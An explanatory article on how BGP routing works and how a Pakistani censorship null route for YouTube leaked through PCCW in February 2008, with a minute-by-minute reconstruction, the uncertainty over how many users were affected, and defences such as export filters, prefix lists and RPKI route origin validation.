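# Pakistan's 2008 YouTube hijack and national internet blocks that spill across borders

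## How does the internet choose a route, and how can a state block a site?

A leaked block is a route that a network creates to cut its own users off from a service, but that spreads to networks in other countries and cuts off their users too. In the best-known case, on 24 February 2008, a block on YouTube meant for Pakistan made the site unreachable for much of the world for about two hours. Blocks have leaked since, most recently in June 2026, when India blocked the messaging service Telegram. Some people are interested in using the same mechanism to cut off a hostile machine on purpose, such as a criminal's server or a computer running an AI system that nobody controls.

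The internet is made up of tens of thousands of separately run networks, with no central authority choosing the routes between them. Each network announces to others which addresses it can reach, and chooses among the routes it is offered by its own rules. A block in one country can spread to others through these announcements.

### Addresses, networks and announcements

A machine on the internet receives traffic at an IP address. In the older but still widely used version of the addressing system, an address is a 32-bit number written as four numbers from 0 to 255, such as 198.51.100.10. Networks handle addresses in blocks, and a prefix identifies a block by its first address and the number of leading bits that all its addresses share. The prefix 198.51.100.0/24 fixes the first 24 bits and leaves 8 free, which makes 256 addresses. Each increase of one in the number after the slash halves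 the block. *Classless Inter-domain Routing (CIDR)* (Fuller and Li, 2006) lists 1,024 addresses for a /22 and one for a /32.

The networks that trade these prefixes are called autonomous systems (ASes). In *A Border Gateway Protocol 4 (BGP-4)*, Rekhter, Li and Hares (2006) describe an AS as a set of routers (machines that forward packets of data) under a single technical administration. However it is organised internally, an AS presents other networks with one consistent picture of the destinations it can reach. Each AS has a number; Pakistan Telecom's is AS17557. ASes use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to exchange routes. The 2006 text still defines BGP, though Rekhter, Li and colleagues (2026) have a draft replacement with the same title.

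A BGP announcement pairs a prefix with a path, the list of ASes that the announcement has crossed. The AS that first announces the prefix, called the origin, is last in the list, and each AS that passes the announcement on adds its number to the front. A router announces only routes that it uses. To take a route back, it sends a withdrawal, announces a replacement for the same prefix, or closes the session with its neighbour, which cancels every route it had announced over that session.

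The basic protocol doesn't check whether the AS originating a prefix has any right to it, so any AS can announce a prefix that someone else holds. *BEAR* (2025), a paper on the automated analysis of BGP incidents, attributes this weakness to a design that put function and growth ahead of security. Operators have since added filters and a system of signed certificates that partly fix the problem.

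### Customers, transit providers and peers

Networks choose which traffic to carry mainly for financial reasons. As Freedman (2010) explains in *Interdomain Routing Policy*, a Princeton lecture, a customer pays a transit provider to carry its traffic to and from the rest of the internet, while two peers typically exchange traffic without payment. A network therefore earns money by carrying its customers' traffic, but not by carrying traffic between two networks that don't pay it.

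A network therefore usually passes its customers' routes to everyone, because customers pay it to carry their traffic. It passes routes from a peer or a provider only to its customers. Lecturers at Princeton University teach this as one of the Gao-Rexford conditions, named after the computer scientists Lixin Gao and Jennifer Rexford, who showed that routing settles into a stable state without central coordination if networks follow a few such rules.

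This rule can spread leaked blocks. Once a transit provider accepts a bad route from a customer, it is normal and correct for the provider to send it to every neighbour.

### The two rules of choice

A router often holds several routes that would serve for the same packet, and it chooses among them in two separate operations.

When there are several routes for exactly the same prefix, BGP chooses first by local policy. The operator assigns each route a degree of preference, and Rekhter and colleagues leave the basis for it entirely to the operator. If routes tie on preference, the router chooses the one with the fewest ASes in its path, and a series of minor criteria settles any remaining tie. BGP does not directly consider speed. *Latency-Aware Inter-domain Routing* (2024) documents cases in which BGP missed shorter paths because it compares attributes in a fixed order and has no single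 measure of performance.

Operators can set their preferences however they like, but most also do this for financial reasons. The measurement study *On Inferring and Characterizing Internet Routing Policies* found that networks prefer routes from customers over those from peers and providers, and typically prefer peers over providers. Lecture notes from Brown University list the motive for this ordering as "make or save money", ahead of performance. Researchers still model the internet this way. *Understanding the Stealthy BGP Hijacking Risk in the ROV Era* (2026) ranks customer routes first, then peer routes, then provider routes. It then picks the shortest path and breaks ties at random. This model describes typical behaviour, and individual networks depart from it.

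Under the longest-match rule, a router forwards each packet using the longest prefix that contains the destination address, meaning the smallest block. Bellovin (2008), in *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube*, compares a more specific route to an announcement of one street within a city. A /24 and a /25 inside it are different prefixes, so BGP never compares their routes. The router normally keeps both and uses the /25 for all traffic to its half of the addresses, regardless of path length or the operator's preference among neighbours.

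Networks cannot refuse all more-specific routes, because these routes have legitimate uses. For example, a company that changes provider but keeps its old addresses needs its new provider to announce a small block inside the old provider's large one. According to Fuller and Li, by March 2005 the global routing table held about 85,000 more-specific routes in addition to about 75,000 base blocks.

### A worked example

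Take four invented networks, with addresses and AS numbers from the ranges reserved for documentation:

- Riverbank Video (AS64496) holds 198.51.100.0/24 and runs its site at 198.51.100.10.
- Northern Transit (AS64500) is Riverbank's transit provider.
- Southern Transit (AS64501) is a peer of Northern.
- Lowland Telecom (AS64497) is a customer of Southern, in a country whose government has ordered a block on Riverbank's site.

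On a normal day, Riverbank announces its /24 to Northern. Because Riverbank is a customer, Northern adds its own number to the path and passes the route to everyone. Southern receives the path 64500 64496 from Northern, which is a peer, so it passes the route only to its own customers. Lowland receives the path 64501 64500 64496, and its users can watch videos.

Now Lowland's engineers create a route for 198.51.100.0/24 that discards all traffic, and mistakenly announce it to Southern. Southern then has two routes for the prefix, one from a peer and one from its customer Lowland. It picks the customer route, and would do so even if that path were longer. Southern's traffic for Riverbank goes to Lowland, which discards it. Southern also passes the route to Northern, but Northern keeps its direct customer route to Riverbank. As a result, Southern's customers lose access to the site while Northern's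 keep it. A network that buys transit from both receives two provider routes, each two ASes long. Unless its operator prefers one, a minor tie-breaking rule decides whether its users can reach Riverbank.

Suppose instead that Lowland blocks only the half of the range that contains the site, 198.51.100.0/25, and leaks the route for that half. There is no other route for the /25, so Southern accepts the leaked one and passes it to Northern, which installs it beside the /24 it already has. A packet for 198.51.100.10 matches both prefixes at Northern. Northern uses the /25 because it is more specific, and sends the packet through Southern to Lowland, even though Northern has a direct link to Riverbank. Addresses in the other half of the range, from 198.51.100.128 upwards, still work.

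Even a network that rejects the /25 can lose access to the site. If its route to the correct /24 passes through Northern, Northern forwards its packets along the /25. Access returns once Lowland withdraws the /25 and the withdrawal has spread, because the /24 stayed in the routing tables.

The address blocks here are smaller than those in real incidents. Many networks reject routes for blocks smaller than a /24, so a leak that spreads worldwide usually involves a /24 or larger. In 2008 it was a /24 inside YouTube's larger block.

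### Hijack or leak?

Writers on routing use the word "hijack" inconsistently. In a hijack, a network announces a prefix that it has no right to originate. Some authors use the term only for malicious announcements. For example, *Ain't How You Deploy* (2024), an analysis of BGP security policies, attributes prefix hijacking to a "malevolent entity". The term commonly covers mistakes too, because other networks' routers react to both in the same way.

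*Problem Definition and Classification of BGP Route Leaks* (Sriram, Montgomery and colleagues, 2016) defines a leak as "the propagation of routing announcement(s) beyond their intended scope", where the policies of the networks involved set the scope. In the textbook case, a customer with two transit providers passes a route from one to the other. Packets still arrive, by a detour through the customer, unless the customer's links cannot carry the load. This leak is not a hijack, because the prefix and the path are genuine. A hijack can also happen without a leak, as when a spammer announces someone else's addresses to the whole internet, because the spammer intended the announcement to travel that far.

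A leaked block is normally both a hijack and a route leak, because the blocking network originates a prefix that belongs to someone else and the route spreads further than anyone intended. Sriram and colleagues' classification of route leaks includes networks that announce a prefix as if they were its origin, such as Indosat, which discarded the traffic it attracted in April 2014. It also includes internal more-specific routes that are announced to other networks by accident, as when two ASes leaked about 22,000 of them in August 2014. This classification is wider than their explanation of the definition, which refers to a route that an AS has learned from another and, read narrowly, would exclude a route that an operator typed in by hand.

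Such events are both route leaks and BGP hijacks, which explains why two documents from the internet's standards bodies label the 2008 incident differently. *Technical Considerations for Internet Service Blocking and Filtering* (Barnes, Cooper and colleagues, 2016) calls it a route leak, while *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques* (Hall, Aaron and colleagues) lists it under BGP hijacking.

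### Four ways to block a site

Barnes and colleagues think the cleanest way to block a service is to switch it off at the server. A government that objects to a foreign site usually has no power over the server, so it turns to the internet providers in its own territory. These providers have four main tools for blocking a site.

**False answers to name lookups.** Before a browser can contact a site, it asks a domain name system (DNS) server for the site's address. A provider can make its own DNS servers return a wrong address, or none. This costs little, because the provider already runs the servers. It blocks everything under the name, including mail, but spares unrelated sites at the same address and creates no route. Users can easily evade it by switching to a public DNS server abroad. Turkey relied on this method against Twitter and YouTube in March 2014, and Hall and colleagues report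 that Twitter grew more popular until Turkish providers also blocked addresses.

**Packet filters on addresses.** A router compares each packet with a list of forbidden addresses and drops the matches. Bellovin calls this kind of access list the obvious way to keep users from a destination. Users can't get around the block by changing DNS servers and need some sort of relay instead. Such lists are trivial on some routers but hard to run on a provider's main ones, and Hall and colleagues put the limit at a few thousand addresses. The method also blocks every service that shares an address with the target. China once dropped all traffic to the code-hosting site GitHub for three days over a single repository. The filter can also miss its target, because a big service may use thousands of addresses and a small one can move to a new address by changing one DNS record. An ordinary filter is separate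 from the routing table, so it gives BGP no route to announce.

**Inspection of traffic.** Equipment for deep packet inspection examines the contents of a connection as well as its address, so it can single out one site among many at the same address. Hall and colleagues rank it among the most expensive methods; operators typically copy the traffic and analyse it on a cluster of dedicated machines. Encryption hides most of the contents, although many connections still reveal the site's name in clear text as they open. The right packets must also pass through the equipment, which Barnes and colleagues consider a serious difficulty in networks with many exits, because the two directions of a conversation often take different paths. Inspection does not create a route, and its blocks can be very narrow or, after a configuration error, much too broad.

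A null route is a routing-table entry that discards all traffic for a prefix. It needs no new equipment and takes a line or two of configuration. Because routers follow the longest match, a null route for a small block overrides any route for a larger block learned from the rest of the internet. A null route for a /24 blocks all 256 addresses and every service on them. *YouTube IP Hijacking* (Harrowell, 2008), a post to a network operators' mailing list, quotes a message from Jim Mercer, who had helped to build internet providers in Pakistan. Mercer described the use of BGP announcements against specific content as "fairly quick and sure", but said that moving the content was a quick way around it.

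Of the four methods, only the null route creates a route that BGP can carry abroad. A large provider has many routers at its edges, and typing the same entry into each is tedious, so the engineers enter it once and let BGP copy it to the others. The block is then a BGP route, and only the configuration of the border routers keeps it from reaching customers, peers and transit providers. Rekhter and colleagues say only that an operator may inject routes from other sources into BGP and should control their distribution through configuration.

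The software has no good way to detect the mistake, because null routes also have a routine, legitimate use. A network that announces one large block must discard packets for any part of it that it cannot deliver, or they would circle between the network and its provider. Fuller and Li note that operators typically do this with a null route for the same block they announce. Announcing a null-routed block to other networks is therefore standard practice, and the routing table does not record whether the block belongs to the operator or to a foreign video site.

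*Leaked Censorship*, a post by the routing-monitoring company Qrator, describes static routes, sometimes spread locally through BGP, as the most popular way to carry out a state's blocking order. This ranking deserves some caution because Qrator gives no count and, as a company that monitors BGP, is more likely to see the blocks that appear there. But providers do use the method often, and some of these routes leak out. A leak also hurts the blocking provider, because foreign traffic for a popular site can overwhelm its links.

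### What route collectors can and cannot show

Most knowledge of leaked blocks comes from two public archives of BGP messages: RIPE RIS, run by the European address registry, and RouteViews, at the University of Oregon. Both operate route collectors, machines that receive announcements but forward no traffic. *BEAR* describes how the collectors depend on networks that volunteer to send their routes, many of them at the exchange points where networks interconnect. The archives record when each announcement or withdrawal arrived, which volunteer sent it, and the prefix, path and origin. These records are enough to time a leak closely and to identify the AS that started it and the providers that passed it on.

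The collectors' data is incomplete. A router announces only the routes it uses, so a collector does not receive a bad route that a volunteer rejected. Networks that send no data to a collector may also have accepted the leak without it being recorded. A null route that stays inside the country appears in the data only if the blocking network, or one of its neighbours there, is a volunteer and includes the route in its feed. A volunteer may also report a correct route while its users cannot reach the site, as with the network in the example that rejected the /25 but still could not reach Riverbank.

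The main limitation of collectors is that they record routes, not traffic. If a third of the volunteer networks carried a leaked route, the share of the world's users who lost the service could be larger or smaller, because one network may serve a small university and another a whole country. The archives also don't record how many people tried to connect. Even the listed path is not always reliable, because a route that summarises several others can lead packets through networks it does not name. Estimating harm requires traffic measurements or tests from users' machines. Kentik, which sells network monitoring, combines BGP records with traffic data so that its customers can confirm the scope of an incident.

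## How did a block ordered in Pakistan take YouTube offline worldwide?

On Friday 22 February 2008 the Pakistan Telecommunication Authority, the country's telecoms regulator, ordered about 70 internet providers to block YouTube. That Sunday one of them, Pakistan Telecom, also blocked it for much of the rest of the world. The route collectors recorded nearly every step, so the technical side of the incident is unusually clear, but the human side and the number of people who lost the site are less certain.

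### The order

The Pakistan Telecommunication Authority's public statement, *PTA's Directive to block Internet Website*, attributed the decision to a meeting of officials from several ministries, including interior and religious affairs. It called a video on YouTube blasphemous and warned of "more unrest and possible loss of life and property". The wording reprinted in JURIST's *Pakistan lifts YouTube ban over ‘blasphemous’ content* (2008) also named Geert Wilders, a Dutch politician who was about to release a film attacking the Quran. According to Spencer's *How a System Error in Pakistan Shut YouTube* (2008), officials feared a repeat of the 2006 riots over a Danish newspaper's cartoons of the prophet Muhammad.

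Some people doubted this explanation. Shahzad Ahmed, a Pakistani civil-rights activist, told Spencer that the government had been looking for an excuse to block the site because users were filling it with videos against President Pervez Musharraf. Ahmed noted that Wikipedia carried the Danish cartoons and remained open. Dawn's *Bid to block YouTube caused breakdown* (2008) also mentioned YouTube clips about rigging in the previous week's election. The regulator rejected the accusation.

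*Internet Routing Insecurity* (McPherson, 2008) describes a letter from the regulator that demanded a block on one YouTube web address and listed the three IP addresses that the domain name system gave for youtube.com: 208.65.153.238, 208.65.153.251 and 208.65.153.253. Blocking them would block access to every video on the site. An official told Spencer that Pakistan Telecom could block only whole sites, not single pages.

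### The route inside Pakistan Telecom

McPherson, then chief research officer at the network security company Arbor Networks, described three ways an engineer could obey such a letter. The engineer can add the addresses to the packet filters on every router interface, enter a null route on every router, or announce one route inside the network, tagged so that the operator's own routers discard the traffic.

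Both kinds of route can leak to other networks. An engineer may forget that the border routers copy manually entered routes into BGP, or the export policy may fail to block a tagged route. McPherson offered these as possibilities, not as findings about Pakistan Telecom's routers.

Observers at the time disagreed about whether Pakistan Telecom had used a null route. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, wrote in *A Pakistani ISP "Hijacks" Youtube* that the company had set up its own machines with YouTube's three addresses, presumably to show users a notice about the ban. Will Hargrave made a similar guess in the mailing-list thread that Harrowell joined. But Brown, Underwood and Zmijewski (2008), of the routing-data company Renesys, wrote in *The Day the YouTube Died*, a talk to network operators, that Pakistan Telecom "apparently null routes" the block.

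The null route account is more likely, because people familiar with the company's network operations described the method to Spencer as "black holing", and nobody giving the other account cited a source inside the company. InternetNews' *Worldwide YouTube Outage Traced to Pakistan* reported that users in Islamabad saw a generic error message rather than a notice about the ban. This supports the null route only weakly, because those users may have been customers of a different provider.

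The method made no difference to users abroad. YouTube's spokesman told Spencer that traffic went to Pakistan and was then dropped, and a handful of substitute machines could not have handled worldwide demand anyway.

The size of the route mattered much more. The three addresses share their first 24 bits, so a single route for 208.65.153.0/24 covers them all, along with 253 others. According to Brown and colleagues, that /24 held all of YouTube's web and DNS servers. Pakistan Telecom could instead have made a separate /32 route for each address. If those had leaked, most foreign networks would probably have rejected them as too small.

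### PCCW's missing filter

At 18:47 Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) on the Sunday, shortly before midnight in Pakistan, Pakistan Telecom began announcing the /24 to one of its transit providers, the Hong Kong-based PCCW Global (AS3491). A provider can keep a list of the prefixes that each customer may announce and reject everything else, but PCCW accepted Pakistan Telecom's route for YouTube's addresses and passed it to its own customers, peers and providers.

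Opinions differed on how bad this lapse was. Martin Brown of Renesys, in a same-day analysis republished as CircleID's *Pakistan Hijacks YouTube*, argued that a provider can and should limit what it accepts from a customer. He noted that Pakistan Telecom announced fewer than 1,000 prefixes, including those it carried for other networks, which is a manageable list. Paul Wall, writing in the thread that Harrowell joined, went further and said that PCCW refused to filter its customers by prefix, as earlier leaks had shown. But when the list's moderator summarized that thread the next day, he included claims that no provider filtered customers this large and asked whether any did. PCCW did not answer Spencer's request for comment.

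Operators had seen far bigger accidents of this type. On 25 April 1997, a router in AS7007, a US company's network, received about 23,000 routes from a customer, split many of them into smaller blocks and announced the result as its own. Bono (1997), in *7007 Explanation and Apology*, wrote that the staff unplugged all their equipment 45 minutes after the trouble began. Other networks kept passing the dead routes to one another until the evening.

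On 24 December 2004, the Turkish operator TTNet announced over 100,000 prefixes, nearly the whole routing table. Popescu, Premore and Underwood (2005), in *The Anatomy of a Leak*, ranked the networks that spread the most bad routes that day. Excluding TTNet, AS3491, the network number PCCW was using in 2008, came second to Telecom Italia. This gives Wall's complaint some support.

In January 2006 the New York power company Con Edison announced about 25 prefixes belonging to organisations it had no previous connection with. Underwood (2006) told other operators the next day, in *oof. panix sidelined by incompetence... again*, that two large carriers, UUNet and Verio, had accepted the announcements.

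None of these three accidents began with a censorship order. By the time of the TTNet leak, some operators already used a simple safeguard that shut down a connection if the neighbour announced more than a set number of routes. Popescu and colleagues thought such caps helped but were not enough. A cap was useless in 2008 because Pakistan Telecom had added only one route.

### Two minutes

RIPE NCC, the European address registry, and Renesys each reconstructed the incident using data from their own collectors. The table compares the times in Brown and colleagues with those in RIPE NCC's *YouTube Hijacking*. All times are UTC on 24 February 2008.

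| Event | Brown and colleagues | RIPE NCC |
|---|---|---|
| Pakistan Telecom's /24 first appears | 18:47:45 | 18:47 |
| 9 networks carry it | 18:48:00 | |
| 47 networks carry it | 18:48:30 | |
| 93 networks carry it | 18:49:00 | |
| The route reaches its widest spread (97 networks in Renesys's data) | 18:49:30 | 18:49 |
| YouTube announces the same /24 | 20:07:25 | 20:07 |
| About 40 networks have dropped the bad route | 20:08:30 | |
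| YouTube announces two /25s | 20:18:43 | 20:18 |
| 25 more networks prefer the /25s | 20:19:37 | |
| Pakistan Telecom's number appears twice in the path | 20:50:59 | 20:51 |
| PCCW withdraws the route | 20:59:39 | 21:01 |

The leak reached its full extent in under two minutes. Brown called this a fairly normal speed in the CircleID version of the analysis. The speed was normal because BGP carried the false route exactly as it carries a correct one. His data came from 170 networks, and most of the affected ones were transit providers with many customers. Almost all of the very largest networks, which keep a route for every destination and have no provider to fall back on, carried the bad route at least briefly.

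The two timelines agree closely until the end, where they differ by more than a minute, probably because they recorded different events. Renesys logged when PCCW withdrew the route. RIPE NCC noted that its collectors received the last unauthorised announcement at 21:01:22, and Thomas (2008), in *hijacked netspace*, gave the same time to the second, using records from the security group Team Cymru. When a route disappears, routers often fall back on a neighbour's stale copy and announce it briefly, until the neighbour withdraws it too. A gap of about 100 seconds between the first withdrawal and the last false announcement is unsurprising.

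### The arithmetic for one address

YouTube had been announcing these addresses only as part of a larger block, 208.65.152.0/22. One of the three addresses in the regulator's letter, 208.65.153.238, illustrates why this legitimate route did not help.

A /22 fixes the first 22 bits of an address. The numbers 208 and 65 account for 16 of them, and the other six are the first six bits of the third number. In binary, 152 is 10011000 and 153 is 10011001. Both begin with 100110, so an address starting with 208.65.153 lies inside the /22, which covers the 1,024 addresses from 208.65.152.0 to 208.65.155.255.

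A /24 fixes all eight bits of the third number, so the route for 208.65.153.0/24 covers only addresses that begin with 208.65.153, including the example address. A router with both routes therefore had two matches for that address, one of 22 bits and one of 24. It used the longer match, no matter how short the path to YouTube was.

The /25s that YouTube later announced fix one more bit, the first bit of the last number. That bit is 0 for numbers up to 127 and 1 for numbers from 128 up. In binary, 238 is 11101110, so the address falls in the upper half.

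| Prefix | Announced by | Last number of the address | Bits matched for 208.65.153.238 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 208.65.152.0/22 | YouTube, throughout | any | 22 |
| 208.65.153.0/24 | Pakistan Telecom from 18:47, YouTube from 20:07 | 0 to 255 | 24 |
| 208.65.153.0/25 | YouTube from 20:18 | 0 to 127 | no match |
| 208.65.153.128/25 | YouTube from 20:18 | 128 to 255 | 25 |

The other two addresses end in 251 and 253, so they are also in the upper half. Only the upper /25 could therefore restore the website's addresses, while the lower /25 protected whatever else YouTube kept in the block.

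Balakrishnan, in a handout for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, attributed the scale of the outage to the longest-match rule. PCCW cut itself and its customers off from YouTube by accepting the route, but the rule made the problem nearly global. If Pakistan Telecom had leaked a route for the whole /22, many networks would have kept sending traffic to YouTube.

### YouTube's first repair: a matching /24

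YouTube could respond by announcing better routes of its own, since it had no control over the routers at Pakistan Telecom or PCCW. At 20:07, almost 80 minutes after the leak, it announced 208.65.153.0/24.

This only produced a tie, because both routes now matched 24 bits and each network fell back on its ordinary rules for choosing between neighbours. In *Tubular Routing*, Huston (2008) described networks near YouTube switching back, while those near PCCW kept sending their traffic to Pakistan. PCCW had commercial reasons to prefer the route from its paying customer. Several of the largest providers dropped the bad route within five seconds, and about 40 of the 97 networks that had carried it had done so a minute later.

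Even where the repair worked, it didn't always last. In the Team Cymru data that Thomas reported, the false route vanished at 20:07:43, reappeared at 20:22:42 and vanished again at 20:33:53. Users whose network saw the same changes would have got YouTube back, then lost it again for eleven minutes.

Operators later argued about whether filters had hindered YouTube's response. Ulevitch (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of hijack*, wrote that, from what he could see, none of YouTube's transit providers seemed to have accepted the new /24, only its peers. A provider that accepts only the prefixes on a customer's list will also reject a smaller block that the customer announces in an emergency. He wanted providers to allow a range of prefix sizes.

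McPherson (2008), in *RIPE NCC publishes case study of youtube.com hijack*, disagreed. He attributed Ulevitch's observation to path length and to many providers' preference for customers' routes. He also argued that looser filters would help hijackers, who would move on to smaller blocks. In his view, announcing smaller blocks "only half fixes the problem", and networks should have refused Pakistan Telecom's route to begin with.

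The Renesys timings don't fit well with Ulevitch's observation. Renesys recorded YouTube announcing the /24 to its providers at 20:07:25, large providers switching almost at once, and YouTube's peers receiving the route only at 20:28:12. Its order of events is more likely to be right because it drew on data from 170 networks, while Ulevitch had a single vantage point. His general worry about strict filters is still reasonable, and would apply to any victim whose providers filter routes against a fixed list.

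### The two /25s

Eleven minutes after announcing its own /24, YouTube tried to regain its traffic by splitting the block in two and announcing both halves. Routers choose the most specific route they have, which is how Pakistan Telecom had diverted the traffic in the first place. Any router that received the upper /25 would therefore send traffic for the website to YouTube, regardless of which /24 it preferred.

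Most routers never received YouTube's /25. RIPE NCC found YouTube's /22 in the routes of 112 collector peers, the volunteer networks that feed its collectors, its /24 in those of 105, and its /25 in those of only 21. These counts cover YouTube's own routes, and *YouTube Hijacking* (Antony, Karrenberg and colleagues, 2008), a technical report by RIPE NCC and Roma Tre University, dates them to near the end of the hijack. The 105 is therefore not the number of networks that had carried Pakistan Telecom's route.

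The /25s failed to spread because most networks discarded routes for blocks smaller than a /24 to keep the routing table small enough for their routers. Huston put the table at about 250,500 prefixes in March 2008, and Brown and colleagues estimated that it would grow to about ten million if every network split its addresses into /24s. Allowing /25s would double that maximum. The limit was a custom rather than a protocol rule, so some networks ignored it. Renesys found that 12.5 per cent of the /25s it saw were reachable globally.

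YouTube's /25s fixed the problem in the networks they reached but had almost no effect elsewhere. Renesys counted 25 more networks that preferred the /25s within a minute. With the 40 that had already left the bad route, about 65 of 97 networks had recovered, and roughly a third were still sending traffic to Pakistan.

Some networks that rejected the /25 would still have benefited from it, if their packets passed through a network that had accepted it.

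### PCCW acts

The rest of the fix came from PCCW. Simon Lockhart wrote in the same thread as Harrowell that several people, including YouTube staff, had phoned PCCW's operations centre, and that PCCW said it was shutting down its links to Pakistan Telecom.

At about 20:51, Lockhart saw the bad route's path change from "3491 17557" to "3491 17557 17557", though the route stayed up. Operators often repeat their own network number to make a path look longer, usually on a backup link that they want other networks to avoid. Lockhart guessed that PCCW had closed the main link and that the route was still arriving over a backup. RIPE NCC observed the same change on every prefix that Pakistan Telecom originated through PCCW. That fits his guess better than a deliberate attempt to help YouTube, since an engineer fixing one route had no reason to lengthen all the others.

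The longer path helped, whether or not it was accidental. Antony and colleagues published paths from RIPE NCC's own network, AS3333, that show how. Before the repeated number was added, its path to the false route ran through three networks: AS12859, PCCW and Pakistan Telecom. The path it later used to reach YouTube also ran through three: AS3356, AS3549 and YouTube. The repeated number lengthened the Pakistani path to four entries, and at 20:52 AS3333 switched to the YouTube path.

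The longer path could not sway a network whose operator ranked PCCW's route higher, though, nor one whose alternative was longer still.

PCCW withdrew the route at about 21:00, which ended the hijack everywhere because networks no longer had the false /24 to prefer. Brown and Huston both wrote that PCCW disconnected Pakistan Telecom. RIPE NCC reported more exactly that PCCW withdrew all the prefixes that Pakistan Telecom itself originated, but continued to carry those of other Pakistani networks that reached it through Pakistan Telecom. RIPE NCC's version is more trustworthy because it is based on routes that its collectors kept receiving.

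The remedy cut the path through PCCW to Pakistan Telecom's legitimate prefixes as well as the false one, so traffic to the legitimate prefixes had to come in through Pakistan Telecom's other providers.

### How many people lost YouTube?

Most news reports carried the figure of two-thirds, which came from Renesys's estimate that "a bit more than two-thirds of the Internet" saw the hijacked prefix. The Associated Press story that ABC News printed as *Pakistan causes YouTube outage for two-thirds of world* changed this to two-thirds of the global internet population.

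The estimate is a share of networks, not of people, and it is hard to reproduce. Renesys counted the bad route in 97 of the 170 networks it drew on, or 57 per cent. Brown may have given more weight to large networks, but he did not explain in the CircleID post how he got from 57 per cent to his estimate, and he admitted there that the spread was hard to describe exactly.

RIPE NCC declined to make any such estimate and warned that its BGP data can't be used to determine how many sites had their YouTube traffic hijacked. The data therefore can't be used to count the viewers affected either.

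The length of the outage is uncertain too. Bellovin wrote that it lasted about an hour. Renesys said it ranged from thirty minutes for some customers to a little over two hours, and told the Associated Press that Asia had the longest outages. The upper end matches the routing data, in which the false route lasted two hours and twelve minutes.

The lower end is puzzling because YouTube's first repair came nearly 80 minutes after the leak, so a network that took the bad route at 18:49 and did nothing should have been without YouTube for at least that long. Some operators may have noticed the problem and filtered the route themselves. The moderator of the operators' list mentioned that they could act without waiting for PCCW by rejecting everything that came from AS17557.

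The evidence supports saying that YouTube was offline in much of the world for about two hours. The bad route reached most of the large networks for which there are data, on several continents, and those networks carried traffic for many others. Any estimate of the percentage of users affected would be a guess.

### Denials, and the end of the ban

The regulator denied responsibility for the worldwide outage. "We are not hackers. Why would we do that?" its head, Shahzada Alam Malik, told the Associated Press, in a remark quoted in Brown and colleagues' slides. He suggested that there had been a malfunction elsewhere. The regulator's spokeswoman, Nabiha Mahmood, said in AP's *Pakistan lifts YouTube restrictions* (2008) that it was not responsible for "technical hitches" and that their cause was unclear. Another official, who would not be named, conceded to InternetNews that the block might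 have affected the worldwide service by mistake.

The routing data contradict Malik's denial about where the fault lay. Renesys, RIPE NCC and Team Cymru all recorded Pakistan Telecom's network as the origin of the false route, and YouTube also traced the trouble to a network in Pakistan. Malik was probably right about intent, however. The regulator had asked for a domestic block and ran none of the routers concerned, and it is hard to see what Pakistan Telecom could have gained by drawing the world's YouTube traffic onto its own links.

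The engineers who wrote about the case agreed that it was an accident. Huston called it incompetence, and in Waterman's *How Pakistan crashed YouTube* (2008), Marcus Sachs of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, said it looked like a router engineer's mistake. They differed mainly in emphasis. Senki's *YouTube Black Hole*, an operator's commentary, held that the problem was the leak of the route that triggered the block, not the block itself. Huston thought that Pakistan Telecom had picked the wrong tool from the start, because it is risky to put a local rule in a system built to tell the whole internet where addresses are. He also faulted PCCW for not filtering, and the large carriers for trusting one another's routes.

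On Tuesday 26 February, the regulator told the 70 providers to restore access. YouTube had removed the clip by then. According to AP, Pakistani users could watch other videos featuring Wilders that were still on the site.

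## What can stop a leaked block from spreading?

In 2008 the false route for YouTube spread from Pakistan Telecom through its provider, PCCW, to much of the world. A blocking network can keep such a route inside its own network, its provider can reject it, and distant networks can discard it if both fail. Pakistan Telecom and PCCW had the tools to do this in 2008, but most distant networks did not. Signed certificates now help distant networks discard false routes, and would probably stop a repeat of the YouTube leak, but not every leaked block.

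### Inside the blocking network

The surest defence is to block a site without creating a BGP route that could leak. Operators can do this with packet filters, or with null routes that they never copy into BGP. They now have much less reason to distribute null routes through BGP, because software can configure many routers at once.

An operator that still wants BGP to carry the block between its own routers can attach a label, called a community, to the route. A router that receives a route with the NO_EXPORT community must not announce it outside its own AS. If the route reaches the transit provider with this label attached, the provider doesn't pass it on to other networks, but it still uses the route, so everyone whose traffic crosses the provider loses the site. The label works only if the configuration attaches it and the routers preserve it, and some routers drop communities unless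 configured to send them.

An export filter works without labels. The operator lists the prefixes that it and its customers hold, and its border routers announce only those. A null route for a foreign site is not on the list, so it stays inside the network even if the engineer who created it forgot every other precaution. A filter that lists only the routes to hold back is much weaker, because someone has to remember to update it for every new block.

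These precautions take little effort, but other networks can't make an operator take them. Cloudflare (2026), a US company that carries traffic for many websites, counted eleven route leaks by the Venezuelan provider CANTV in about a month from the start of December 2025. Cloudflare thought the leaks, which were not blocks, suggested inadequate rules on which routes CANTV accepted and announced.

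### Customer lists at the transit provider

The next defence is the list of permitted prefixes that PCCW failed to apply to Pakistan Telecom. Providers usually build these lists from routing registries, public databases in which networks record their customers and the prefixes they originate. Any errors or gaps in those records carry over into the lists, which can also get very long. Ytti (2026) reported problems with generating large lists in several makers' router software, in a post to the North American operators' mailing list.

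Ytti suggested replacing the lists with route origin validation (ROV), which tests whether the right network originated a route, and a path filter, which rejects a route if its path includes networks that should not be behind the customer that sent it. In his example, a customer announces Google's addresses, perhaps because of a faulty optimisation tool. ROV rejects the route if the customer appears as the origin, and the path filter rejects it if Google does.

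ROV and a path filter together stop a leaked block only if the blocked site has signed for its addresses. Otherwise ROV has nothing to compare the route with, and the path filter permits the route because it lists only the customer's own network number. A prefix list would catch the route, so providers that drop their lists lose some protection against leaked blocks.

### How a network signs for its addresses

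The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) lets the holder of an address block state which AS may originate it, in a form that any other network can check. The statement is called a Route Origin Authorization (ROA). Li, Wan and Chung (2026), in *Demystifying RPKI-Invalid Prefixes*, describe how it gets from the holder to a router:

1. The holder obtains a certificate that ties its addresses to a cryptographic key. The chain of certificates leads back to one of the five regional internet registries, the bodies that register address blocks.
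2. The holder creates a ROA containing a prefix, the number of the AS that may originate it and, optionally, a maximum length. It signs the ROA with a certificate derived from its own.
3. The ROA goes into a public repository, run by a registry or by an organisation to which a registry has delegated the job.
4. Other networks run software that downloads the ROAs, checks the signatures and discards any that fail.
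5. The software sends the resulting list of prefixes, lengths and AS numbers to the network's routers, which compare incoming routes with it.

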